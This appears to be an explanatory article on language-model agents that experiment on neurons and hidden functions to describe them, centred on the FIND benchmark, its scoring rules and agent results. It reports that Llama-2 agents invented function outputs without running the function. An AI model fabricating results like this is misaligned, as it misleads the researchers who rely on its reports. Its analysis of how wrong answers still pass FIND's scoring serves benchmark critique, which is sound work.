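# Automated Interpretability Agents for Vision Models and Function Description

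## What is a neuron description, and why let an agent run the experiments?

An automated interpretability agent is a language model that runs its own experiments on part of another AI system, such as one neuron of an image classifier, and then describes in words what that part does. It belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks have learned. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and a set of artificial functions to test it on. In 2024, much the same team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced MAIA, an agent for vision models. Before these agents, researchers either studied a neuron by hand or used a program that labeled it from examples prepared in advance.

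### Neurons, activations and exemplars

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "labrador" or "school bus". It computes the label using layers of small components called neurons, or units. For each input, a neuron returns a number called its activation, and a high activation means the neuron responds strongly. In the convolutional networks common in vision, what researchers call a neuron applies one pattern detector at every position in the picture. This produces a map of numbers showing where the neuron responded, and researchers often average the map when they need a single number.

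Training adjusts a network until it produces the right labels, and what any one neuron responds to is a by-product that someone has to discover afterwards. The usual first step is to run a large collection of images through the network, record the neuron's activation on each, and look at the images with the highest activations, called the neuron's exemplars. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, define the exemplar set as every input whose activation exceeds some threshold; in practice they keep the top 15 images and mark the regions where the neuron was active. One of their neurons, in a network that classifies scenes, responds to patches of grass near animals but not to grass with no animal nearby. A description is a statement, in words or in code, of what a component does, such as "grass near animals" for this neuron.

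Descriptions let researchers search a network for neurons by keyword. Hernandez and colleagues did this with classifiers that other researchers had trained on photographs with the faces blurred to protect privacy. They searched the descriptions for words like "face" and "nose" and found 142 face-selective neurons, compared with 213 in models trained on unblurred photographs, so blurring had reduced the models' sensitivity to faces without removing it. The team also trained a classifier on pictures of which half had the correct class name printed in the corner. It was 58.8% accurate on test pictures with random class names there. Deleting 13 neurons whose descriptions mentioned text raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. When the team chose how many neurons to delete without using any of the misleading pictures, the gain was 3.1 points.

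Some neurons have no short description. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no subtle trait. They call such a neuron polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over many neurons. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), though, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition. Polysemantic neurons are easy to misdescribe, because "cat faces" may fit most of the images that activate the neuron most strongly and still leave out the cars.

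Single neurons are worth describing because, though imperfect units of meaning, they are much better than arbitrary combinations of neurons. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) mixed the neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier by a random rotation, which loses no information. After the rotation, the number of distinct human concepts that matched a single unit fell by 80%.

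### Describing neurons in one pass

The same paper offered one of the first automatic labelling methods. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, more than a thousand concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, they kept the regions with the top 0.5% of activations and measured their overlap with each concept's marked regions, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. They labelled the neuron with the highest-scoring concept if its score exceeded 0.04, so the method could not assign a concept missing from Broden. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of these labels at the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. At the first convolutional layer, they accepted 37%, compared with 82%.

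Hernandez and colleagues removed the fixed vocabulary. For each of about 20,000 neurons, they had three people caption the exemplars, then trained a captioning model on those captions. Their method, MILAN, picks the description d that scores highest on log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), where E is the exemplar set. The first term favours captions that a person would give those images. The second penalises captions that a person might give to any neuron, and λ, set at 0.2, controls the strength of the penalty. MILAN's mistakes show how much it depended on its training captions. For example, it labelled brass instruments as noodle dishes and a neuron for crowds as "athletes".

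*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons without captions. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. Given a set of unlabelled images and a list of 20,000 common English words, the method computes how well each word fits each image, then gives the neuron the word whose scores best match its activations. It labelled five layers of a standard classifier in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng also tested it on the output layer, where the right answer is known because each neuron stands for one named class. On a scene classifier, it recovered the exact name for 58% of the output neurons they could check, compared with 44% for Network Dissection.

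The approach reached language models in May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. *Automated Interpretability*, class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the procedure. The team ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 and, for each neuron, gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated it most, with the activation on each token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. A second model, the simulator, received the explanation and a new text without the true activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, reached 0.8, and OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the same title that the vast majority of explanations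 scored poorly.

All four are one-pass methods that write a description from results prepared beforehand and run no further experiments. This makes them cheap, and they have become cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, later estimated that such a pipeline could explain 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. These features are directions in a network's activations that a second network has learned to separate. An agent makes dozens of model calls for one neuron, so its extra expense needs a justification.

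### What prepared examples leave open

Suppose that every one of a neuron's top 15 images shows a dog on a lawn. The neuron might respond to dogs. It might respond to grass, if the dataset happens to contain few good lawns without dogs, or only to the two together. More images of the same sort, however many, will not decide the matter, but two new ones nearly do:

| Test image | If "dog" | If "grass" | If "dog on grass" | If "dog or grass" |
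|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | high | high | high | high |
| Dog on a kitchen floor | high | low | low | high |
| Empty lawn | low | high | low | high |

Each candidate description now predicts a different column. Real results are messier, since activations come in degrees and a picture of an empty lawn may differ from the first picture in lighting or camera angle as well as in the missing dog. An experimenter would test several images of each kind, or remove only the dog from the original photograph.

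MILAN and GPT-4 were given only top-activating examples, so they were fully exposed to this problem. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect did better in principle because they scored a neuron over a whole dataset, where an image of an empty lawn with a low activation would count against "grass". But this works only if the dataset already contains such an image. None of the four methods can detect that the deciding example is missing and create it.

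Judging descriptions by top images misses the same errors. In most studies, crowd workers see the images that activate a neuron most strongly and rate how well a label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this checks only whether the inputs that activate the neuron fit the description, not whether the inputs that fit the description also activate the neuron. The label "grass" would therefore get the highest rating.

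Exemplars give correlational evidence by showing what tends to be present when a neuron's activation is high. Causal evidence comes from changing the input and checking whether the activation changes. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses this distinction to argue for images that a computer builds from noise by raising a neuron's activation step by step, since everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation. Even so, one of these images suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dog heads, and only a more varied set showed that it responded mostly to fur texture. The neuron also responded to a spoon of about the right colour.

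Causally produced pictures also do not necessarily give people causal knowledge. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asked which copy would activate a given neuron more. Without reference images, people were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Seeing either nine computer-built pictures or nine ordinary exemplars raised this to 67%. Both kinds of picture may have helped so little because neither was made to show how covering a patch changes a neuron's activation.

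*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) took 300 of the GPT-2 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on sentences chosen to catch errors in both directions. The neurons activated on 64% of the inputs that fitted their explanations, and 50% of the inputs that activated them fitted the explanations. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. These were the best explanations by the original score, but that score used only five top excerpts and five random ones, so it could miss such errors. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Random text so rarely contains "2001" that the explanation will almost always look perfect, though testing the neuron on "2001" would reveal the error at once.

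Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses a neuron in the way its explanation implies. They gave GPT-2 a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the neuron's activation with the value it takes on another prompt, and checked whether the output changed to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. Changing inputs, as in the table above, can show what activates a neuron, but finding out what the neuron does for the rest of the network requires changing activations inside the network. Most of the agents' work on single neurons examines only what activates them.

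### From one pass to a loop

People have long studied neurons by experiment. To show that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves of varying angle and tightness, and rotated real photographs until one unit stopped responding and the next one started. They report spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and no one can study 307,200 neurons that closely.

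Bills and colleagues took a small step towards automating this part too. They asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its explanation of a neuron, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation, which improved the scores. OpenAI said it eventually wanted models to "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses", as a human researcher would.

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent, in the account that Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, give, when someone gives it a goal and the ability to call outside tools in pursuit of it; it does better still with a prompt to reason between one action and the next. For interpretability the goal is "describe what this neuron does". The essential tool is one that accepts an input of the agent's choosing and returns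 the activation. This is black-box access: the agent can feed in inputs and read outputs, but sees nothing of the machinery between them. The program around the model then repeats a cycle:

1. The agent proposes a hypothesis about the component.
2. It designs an experiment, meaning inputs on which the hypothesis and its rivals predict different results.
3. The program runs those inputs and returns the activations.
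4. The agent keeps, narrows or drops the hypothesis, and goes back to step 2 if doubts remain.
5. When it judges the evidence sufficient, it writes the description.

Because the agent chooses each experiment after seeing the last result, it can follow up on surprises. If an image of a dog on a kitchen floor gives a middling activation, the agent can next try a cat on the same floor and a close-up of a dog's head, which a set of inputs prepared in advance would probably lack. But an agent that settles on "dog" too early and tests only dogs will see many high activations without learning whether the neuron responds to anything else. Since the agent also decides when to stop, it may finish before testing other inputs.

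The cycle has changed little since 2023. A prompt in *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a version of MAIA functions to fetch top exemplars, generate images, edit them and return activations. The instructions are to prefer small experiments and update hypotheses after each one, and the agent must conclude after 25 rounds. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies hypothesis testing and refinement to features inside language models.

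Before we can judge whether such a loop can replace a human experimenter, we need a way to check its descriptions. Nobody knows the correct description of a neuron in a trained network, so a fluent wrong answer can look as good as a correct one, and the scores given to GPT-2's neurons show how easily a grading method can fail to distinguish them. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore started with functions for which they had written the correct descriptions themselves.

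## How can a description be tested against a function whose answer is known?

Two small tests of this kind already existed. OpenAI's study of GPT-2 included a set of puzzles about synthetic neurons, which are made to respond to a stated concept. Schwettmann and colleagues count 19 of these puzzles. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023), Singh, Hsu and colleagues built 54 artificial text modules, functions that take in text and return a number. Each module had a key phrase, such as "related to math". It turned the phrase and the input into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and returned the negative of the distance between them. The "related to math" module therefore gave its highest outputs for text about mathematics.

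Singh and colleagues used the modules to test their method, which summarises the short phrases that produce the highest outputs and then checks each summary on newly written sentences. They compared the answers with the key phrases by hand and found that the method recovered 88% of the key phrases. This fell to 67% when the short phrases came from a randomly chosen dataset, which might contain little relevant to the module.

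Some of the misses may have come from the modules rather than the method. For a module with the key phrase "ungrammatical", the method answered "language", and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a module may represent its phrase imperfectly. Any artificial test object could have this problem, because its label is the right answer only if it matches how the object behaves.

All 54 modules had a single topic, while a real neuron may respond to two unrelated things or deviate from its usual pattern on some inputs. FIND has 2,275 functions, many with such complications built in. Each function is a separate Python script that the agent can run but not read.

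| Family | Functions | Plain example | Example with a complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | x → ax + b | x → (ax + b) + abs(x) |
| String | 1,000 | "apple" → "elppa" | "apple" → "elppb" |
| Concept neurons | 200 | plants and botany | winter sports or plants and botany |
| Factual relations | 75 | country → capital | country → capital, except in Asia |

### Numbers and strings

The numeric functions start from formulas such as straight lines, sine waves, square roots and absolute values, each with a random scale and offset. An agent may try any input from −128 to 128. It must describe the function in words, identify any interval where it behaves oddly, and write Python code that reproduces the function.

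In 15% of the numeric functions, composition joins two formulas by adding or multiplying them. For example, (2x + 1) + |x| equals 3x + 1 when x is positive and x + 1 when x is negative, so an agent that tries only positive numbers will report a single straight line and be wrong for negative numbers.

Another 15% have noise, a random amount added to each output. If the underlying function is 2x + 1, the input 3 might return 7.2 on one call and 6.9 on the next. The agent's prompt includes a warning that outputs may be noisy, and the agent can call the function on the same input several times and average the results.

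Corruption, again in 15% of cases, replaces the function's output with values close to the function's average, either within some interval or everywhere outside it. A finite interval is 5 to 20 units long. When the corruption lies inside it, it covers about 2% to 8% of the range that the agent can test, so an agent that samples every 25 units could easily miss it.

For a further 15% of the functions, Schwettmann and colleagues replaced the formula with a two-layer neural network trained to imitate it on 10,000 points between −100 and 100. The network's outputs only roughly follow the formula, as one would expect of a computation inside a trained model. The agent may also query inputs up to 128, and beyond the training range the network may not follow the formula at all.

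String functions change text by reversing it, capitalising it or replacing one letter with another. Some come from Copycat, a project on analogy-making by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. One of these moves the last letter one step along the alphabet, so "abc" becomes "abd". Compositions, which feed the output of one operation into the next, make up 70% of the string functions. Schwettmann and colleagues left out pairs of operations that cancel each other, such as reversing a word twice.

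These functions pose the same problem as the dog on the lawn, but with an exact answer. One function reverses a word and then replaces every "a" with "b", so "apple" becomes "elppb". A different rule, which reverses the word and then replaces only its last letter with the next letter of the alphabet, also gives "elppb". Testing "banana" distinguishes the two rules in one call, because the first gives "bnbnbb" and the second gives "ananac".

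### Synthetic neurons and factual relations

The remaining 275 functions, which Schwettmann and colleagues call synthetic neural modules, all run on Vicuna-13B, an older, openly available language model. For 140 of them, the hidden answer is a single concept, such as "chess" or "marine biology", taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts. When the agent submits a word, the script prompts Vicuna to return 1 if the word is related to the concept and 0 otherwise.

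The script does not simply pass on Vicuna's 1 or 0. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it might produce next, and the script reads the logits for "1" and "0". It then returns

s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁), where pᵢ = e^(logitᵢ).

If the logit for "1" is 5 and the logit for "0" is 3, s is about 0.88. If the two logits are equal, s is 0.5. s can take any value between 0 and 1 and is used as a neuron's activation.

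The neuron for "road transport" returns 0.98 for "car" and "bus", 0.54 for "scooter", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and less than 0.001 for "boat". MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, a news piece about FIND, labels its example neuron "ground transportation", which would ordinarily include trains, so the low output for "train" counts against that label. The output for "bicycle" is harder to interpret. Bicycles travel on roads, so the 0.41 reflects how Vicuna associates words, and an agent that wrote "motor vehicles on roads" would arguably have described the function better than its official label does.

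Schwettmann and colleagues tested how reliably Vicuna does this job. For each concept, they used ten words that people associated with it and ten words taken from other concepts. The neurons returned 0.85 on average for the associated words and 0.08 for the others, but individual concepts vary a good deal. The averages for "physics" are 0.99 and 0.02, which is close to ideal. The neuron for "hiking" returns only 0.38 on average for words that people link to hiking. The neuron for "the relationship of an element to its class" returns 0.71 for unrelated words, so nearly everything an agent tries may look like a hit, and failure to describe that neuron is weak evidence that the agent is poor at the task.

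Another 60 functions imitate polysemantic neurons by combining two concepts. A neuron for "winter sports or plants and botany" should return a high number for both "skiing" and "tree". An agent that finds the plant concept first may stop there, even though its prompt includes a note that there may be more than one concept.

The last 75 functions use facts about the world, returning the capital of a country, the length of a river or the colour of a gemstone, for example. They cover 25 such relations, each with a plain version and two corrupted ones. The plain country-to-capital function returns "Beijing" for "China". One corrupted version returns "undefined" for every country in Asia, and the other returns it for every country in South America. Schwettmann and colleagues meant the corrupted versions to resemble models that work well in general but fail on one group because of a bias in their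 training data.

An exception like this is hard to spot partly because the function also returns "undefined" for anything that is not a country. "Peru" and "banana" get the same response, and only someone who expects Peru to have a capital will find its response odd. Vicuna also makes mistakes. It was correct on 91.2% of the facts that Schwettmann and colleagues checked, so a single wrong capital might be an ordinary error. The agent would need to try several neighbouring countries to find out.

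### Scoring the answers

FIND has three scoring rules, and a description can pass each of them without being right.

For numeric functions, the benchmark runs the agent's code g beside the true function f and computes a normalised squared error:

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²],

where E is the average over inputs from −128 to 128. A result below 0.1 counts as a success. Dividing by the average square of f makes functions of different sizes comparable, but it also makes some of them very easy. Suppose the function is a sine wave that swings 3 units above and below 20. Code that always returns 20 has an error of about 0.01 and passes comfortably, although it has missed the wave. If the wave instead swings around zero, the rule becomes harsh. Code that has the right shape but gets the period wrong by 5% can drift so far out of step that its error approaches 2, twenty times the limit.

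A description that misses a corrupted interval often passes the test for a similar reason. For example, if the outputs of |x| for x between −10 and 10 are replaced with the function's average, 64, code that returns |x| everywhere has an error of about 0.05. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest that other researchers could score the reported interval separately, which would catch the omission.

For string functions, the benchmark runs both programs on ten test inputs and compares the outputs character by character. This is a demanding test of code, since an agent that finds only one of two operations will usually match nothing. Its weakness is the small number of inputs. If a function replaces "q" with "z" and none of the ten strings contains a "q", code that leaves out the replacement will still match.

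Descriptions in words need different treatment, because "maps countries to capitals" and "returns the seat of government" can describe the same function without sharing a word. Schwettmann and colleagues first tried having GPT-4 compare the agent's description with the correct one. GPT-4 could do this, but it judged "transportation" and "road transportation" to be the same and missed the difference between a relation and the same relation with an exception.

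They settled on what they call a unit test, after the small checks programmers write for code. A language model acts as judge and reads the agent's description along with three input-output pairs. One pair comes from the function the agent described, such as Germany → Berlin. The other two come from other functions of the same type, such as Germany → Europe and ruby → red. If the description is good, the judge should pick Germany → Berlin. For concept neurons, the judge sees only words, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU", and picks the one that fits the description. Each function gets ten of these trios, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

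Schwettmann and colleagues trained a copy of Vicuna as the judge because GPT-4 would have been expensive and later users could not have reproduced its scores once OpenAI retired that version. Given correct descriptions, the trained judge picked the right pair 96% of the time for strings, 98% for concepts and almost always for relations, slightly better than GPT-4 in each case. Without this training, Vicuna was barely above chance. However, the training examples used the correct descriptions of FIND's own functions, so these figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy. More reassuringly, when crowd workers did the same task with GPT-4's descriptions of 25 concept neurons and 25 relations, their scores for each function correlated with the judge's at about 0.9.

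The test is lenient even with an accurate judge, because the two wrong options come from functions chosen at random and mostly have nothing to do with the right one. To pick "Athena" over "skiing" and "GPU", the judge needs only a vague description such as "ancient cultures", even if the neuron responds specifically to Greek mythology. The difference between "transportation" and "road transportation" matters only when a wrong option happens to be a boat or an aeroplane.

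The test also gives little weight to exceptions. For a corrupted relation, only two of the ten trios come from the corrupted part, so a description that omits the exception can still score at least eight. The agents missed the exception in almost all such cases, yet their descriptions of corrupted relations scored slightly higher than those of plain ones. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute this to the test's leniency and suggest adding more examples from the corrupted region.

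Ten trios are also too few to give a reliable score for a single function. In their sample results, Schwettmann and colleagues colour a unit-test score green if it is above 0.33. A judge choosing at random would get four or more out of ten right, and so earn a green mark, 44% of the time. The reported success rates are far steadier because they are averages over 75 or 200 functions.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, distinguish between comparing a description with the correct one and checking whether it gives the same outputs. They mostly used the first method, with a model comparing the two descriptions and giving a mark from 0 to 10. FIND's unit test combines the two, since the judge reads the description but has to choose between outputs. Geng and colleagues also ran a Bayesian algorithm, which weighs the possible rules by how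 well they fit the data, on the same examples they gave a language model. This gives some idea of how much anyone could have worked out from those examples. FIND has no such reference point, so a low score might come from poor reasoning or from too little data.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses neurons with known concepts to test which scoring metrics are reliable. FIND and most similar work instead use known answers to compare methods or individual explanations.

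### What a black-box test leaves out

Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND as a test of skills that are necessary but not sufficient for automated interpretation. An agent that cannot work out that a function returns capitals, even with a clean interface and unlimited tries, is unlikely to interpret a neuron in a real model. Success is weaker evidence, because an interpretability method must ultimately yield useful insights about real models, and FIND does not measure that. It also gives an agent no credit for reporting unintended biases, such as any tendency of Vicuna to associate "men" with mathematics more strongly than "women".

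FIND also gives only black-box access. This suits methods such as Network Dissection and MILAN, which treat a single neuron as a black box, but most interpretability researchers look inside the network. Later test sets for vision agents apply known-answer testing to images, using synthetic vision neurons and 130 models built to rely on a known cue.

A known answer is harder to arrange for the inside of a network. Even when a model runs a script with an obvious correct description, such as one that returns capitals, the model's individual parts have no such description. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) got around this by writing a compiler that turns a readable program into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, so whoever wrote the program knows the network's structure. Their examples include programs that sort a list and check whether parentheses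 match.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark for agents using 84 small transformers. Other researchers had retrained these from compiled transformers so that their weights look more like those of ordinary models. For each model, Khan and colleagues tell the agent which components form the circuit, the set of parts that together carry out the task, and the agent must explain what each part does. The agent can read and alter the model's activations. For example, one model computes what fraction of the symbols so far are "x", with one component marking each "x" and another averaging the marks.

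The 163 components each have a written description and one of five role labels. The labels are easy to score, but the agent did much better on them than on the descriptions. Using GPT-5.4, it chose the right label for 74% of components, while its descriptions scored 0.46 out of 1. With a smaller model, Qwen-3-Coder, the figures were 67% and 0.25. Part of the gap arises because 72 of the 163 components have the same label, so always choosing that label would be right 44% of the time. Khan and colleagues had two judge models score each description and kept the lower score, because they considered crediting a false claim more harmful than undervaluing an incomplete one.

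Purpose-built circuits also reduce the risk that an agent will answer from memory. An agent may have read the published explanation of a famous circuit from a real model during training, and may repeat it without doing any useful experiments. Khan and colleagues therefore left out two models that perform a task whose circuit in GPT-2 is among the best known in the field. FIND's numeric functions have some of the same protection because their scales and offsets are random, although the full set of functions has been public since 2023.

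## How well did language-model agents work out the functions in FIND?

The best agent of 2023 usually worked out roughly what a FIND function did but often got the details wrong. Schwettmann and colleagues built their agents from ordinary language models without training them for the task. A prompt explained the task, and a single command let the model run the function's script on one or more inputs it chose. The run ended when the model wrote its description. They tried four backbones (the pretrained models that do an agent's reasoning): GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama-2, an open model from Meta.

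### Two runs by GPT-4

In one of the two GPT-4 runs that Schwettmann and colleagues published in full, the hidden concept was "road transport". The agent first tested "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". The function returned 0.98 for "car" and almost nothing for the others, so the concept could still have been machines, metal objects or things with wheels.

Rather than follow up on "car" directly, the agent tried four words for emotions along with "bicycle", which returned 0.41, and "airplane", which returned about 0.001. Its guess was now transport, and its next batch included "train", "bus" and "boat" as well as "walking" and "swimming". Only "bus" returned a high value. "Train" returned 0.13 and "boat" almost nothing, so the agent narrowed its guess to ground vehicles. It then tested "motorcycle" (0.95), "scooter" (0.54), and "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship" (all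 near zero). After 25 words in four batches, it concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles.

The last batch was a good experiment because it mixed words that should score high if the guess was right with words that should score high only if the function responded to vehicles of any kind. But the agent's conclusion was less specific than the evidence allowed, since it had already seen the low score for "train". The agent also didn't test the "vehicles" part of its answer, because it never tried a word like "highway", which relates to road transport but is not a vehicle. It was lucky that its first six words included "car".

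The other run used a numeric function,

f(x) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that goes from −1 to 1. Here it keeps the function at 9.7 for low inputs, makes it drop steeply around x = 5.7 and keeps it at 0.7 after that. The agent first tried −129, −128, 0, 128 and 129, and got 9.7 for the first three and 0.7 for the other two. After six more inputs, it looked for a threshold by running the function on every whole number from −50 to 50, although the output at 0 had already ruled out the negative half of that range. The outputs clearly showed the drop, falling from 8.05 at x = 5 to 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8.

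The agent reported that the function drops between −6 and 0, with some noise. The function had no noise, and the reported drop was in the wrong place. The agent's code returned 0.7 at x = 0, but the function had returned 9.7 there in the agent's first batch of tests. The agent had collected the right data but misread it.

This answer would still pass, because its normalised squared error is below the benchmark's limit of 0.1. Over the test range, the squared error integrates to about 97 between −6 and 0 and about 424 above 0, and f² integrates to about 12,600, so the normalised error is 521/12,600, or 0.041. It is this small because the agent's code is wrong only between −6 and about 8, a small part of the 256-unit range, and because f is high over more than half of that range, which makes the denominator large. Code with a sharp drop anywhere from about −10 to 21 would pass. Dividing by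 the variance of f instead would give 0.101, just over the limit. The score hardly depends on the location of the drop, which is what would matter most to anyone who wanted to know where a neuron switches off.

### Scores for the four backbones

Schwettmann and colleagues reported these success rates for agents working alone:

| Backbone | Numeric, code | Strings, code | Strings, words | Concepts, words | Relations, words |
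|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

GPT-4 came first in every column. On the word functions, guessing alone would score about a third, and Llama-2's scores on strings and concepts are at that level. If a description either makes the right choice clear or leaves the judge to guess, a score of s means that the right choice was clear in a share (3s − 1)/2 of cases. By this rough correction, GPT-4's descriptions made the right choice clear in about a third of cases for concepts, two thirds for relations and nearly three quarters for strings.

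On the string functions, the same runs scored 0.23 for code and 0.82 for descriptions in words. A description such as "reverses the word and changes a letter" is enough to pick the right input-output pair out of three, but too vague to write code whose output matches character for character. Which score matters depends on the use. Someone searching a network for components that reverse text could work with the vague description, but it wouldn't help them predict what a component will do with a given input.

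The paper's headline figure is that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues do not explain how they calculated this, and it does not obviously follow from their table. Weighting GPT-4's scores by the number of functions in each family gives a failure rate of 42% if the string functions are graded on its descriptions in words, and 68% if they are graded on its code. A plain average of the five scores gives 46%. "About half" is a reasonable summary, but the weighted result varies by 26 percentage points depending on how the string functions are graded.

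### Did running experiments help?

To test whether interaction helped, Schwettmann and colleagues compared the agent with a one-pass method. For each concept neuron or relation, they gave the model ten inputs with their outputs and asked for a description without further experiments. They call this baseline MILAN, after the captioning method that also works from fixed examples, though here the same language models wrote the descriptions. In a third setup, the agent started with the same ten inputs and could then run its own experiments.

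| Backbone | Concepts: one pass | Concepts: agent alone | Concepts: both | Relations: one pass | Relations: agent alone | Relations: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

On concepts, the one-pass method beat the agent by a wide margin with every backbone. This doesn't fit well with the statement in the paper's introduction that the agents outperform non-interactive methods. On relations, GPT-4 scored slightly higher as an agent (0.78) than with the one-pass method (0.74), a difference of only three of the 75 relation functions.

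The comparison was also uneven, because two of the ten inputs came from a list that people had associated with the function. The other eight were distractors. For the concept "climate", people's associations included "humidity" and "temperature". A model given high outputs for two such words and low outputs for eight unrelated ones has little left to work out. The agent working alone had to search all the words in the language for its first one with a high output. So the gap between 0.56 and 0.89 mainly measures how much it helps to start with two good examples.

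Nobody can write down two associated inputs for a real neuron in advance, because its concept is unknown. Exemplars from a large dataset are a fair substitute if the dataset contains what the neuron responds to. FIND's result can therefore be read as a reason to give an agent a neuron's exemplars at the start.

Comparing "one pass" with "both" shows the effect of further experiments more clearly, because the starting data are the same. For GPT-4, further experiments added nothing on concepts and 0.18 on relations. GPT-3.5 gained 0.07 on concepts and 0.04 on relations. The two Llama-2 models gained at most 0.04 on concepts, and the smaller one lost a little on relations. GPT-4's larger gain on relations makes sense. Two good examples nearly settle a concept, at least by a lenient test, and 0.89 was already close to the 0.98 that correct descriptions received. A relation such as "river to length"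 can still be ambiguous after two examples, and trying a few more rivers clears it up.

Even this comparison does not isolate the value of choosing experiments, because an agent that runs experiments gets more data than the one-pass method and more chances to reason in writing. Separating these effects would require a one-pass condition with the same amount of extra data, chosen at random or by someone else. FIND had no such condition, but later work did.

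### Where the searches went wrong

Llama-2's main problem was that it often did not run the function. In a run on the "journalism" neuron, it wrote that "dog" had returned 0.8, "tree" 0.4, "car" 0.6 and "house" 0.3, and concluded that the function responds to physical objects. It had made up all four numbers in a single message, before the function had returned anything. Schwettmann and colleagues tried several system prompts and kept the best one, but the problem remained. The two Llama-2 agents exchanged messages with the function 1.4 times per run on average, compared with 2.1 times for GPT-3.5 and 4.1 for GPT-4.

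When GPT-4 ran experiments, it tended to start with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", although the prompt had asked for common and obscure words, both concrete and abstract, from many categories. Simple words were enough for "road transport", but for narrow concepts such as "The New York Times" or "arachnids and arachnology", everyday words all return values close to zero, which gives the agent no hint of what to try next. The scores suggest that the hard part was finding a first word that produced a high output. Given the same ten inputs, GPT-3.5 scored 0.81 on concepts and GPT-4 scored 0.89. When both could also run experiments, the difference shrank to 0.01.

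The agents also missed nearly all the exceptions in the corrupted relations, although the prompt included an explicit question about whether the rule failed in part of the domain. Schwettmann and colleagues think the agents tried too few inputs. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so an agent that tried ten countries at random would miss South America slightly more than half the time. It would be much less likely to miss Asia. Even an agent that got a strange "undefined" would need another round of experiments to follow up on it, and GPT-4 averaged only about four rounds.

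### Later models on hidden functions

There appear to be no published FIND scores for newer models. Several later benchmarks set a similar task, though, and they show large gains.

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to FIND's code tasks. It tests agents on 1,114 hidden Python functions taken from public programming benchmarks. The agent starts with ten input-output examples, can query the function for more, up to a limit of 30, and must write code that behaves identically. It can also make two calls to a testing tool that searches for an input on which its code and the hidden function disagree. The agent sees any input the tool finds and can revise its code. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rebuilt 28.7% of the functions. A small reasoning model from early 2025, o3-mini, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, rebuilt 52.7%. On average, o3-mini looked at 16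 examples and GPT-4o looked at 25.

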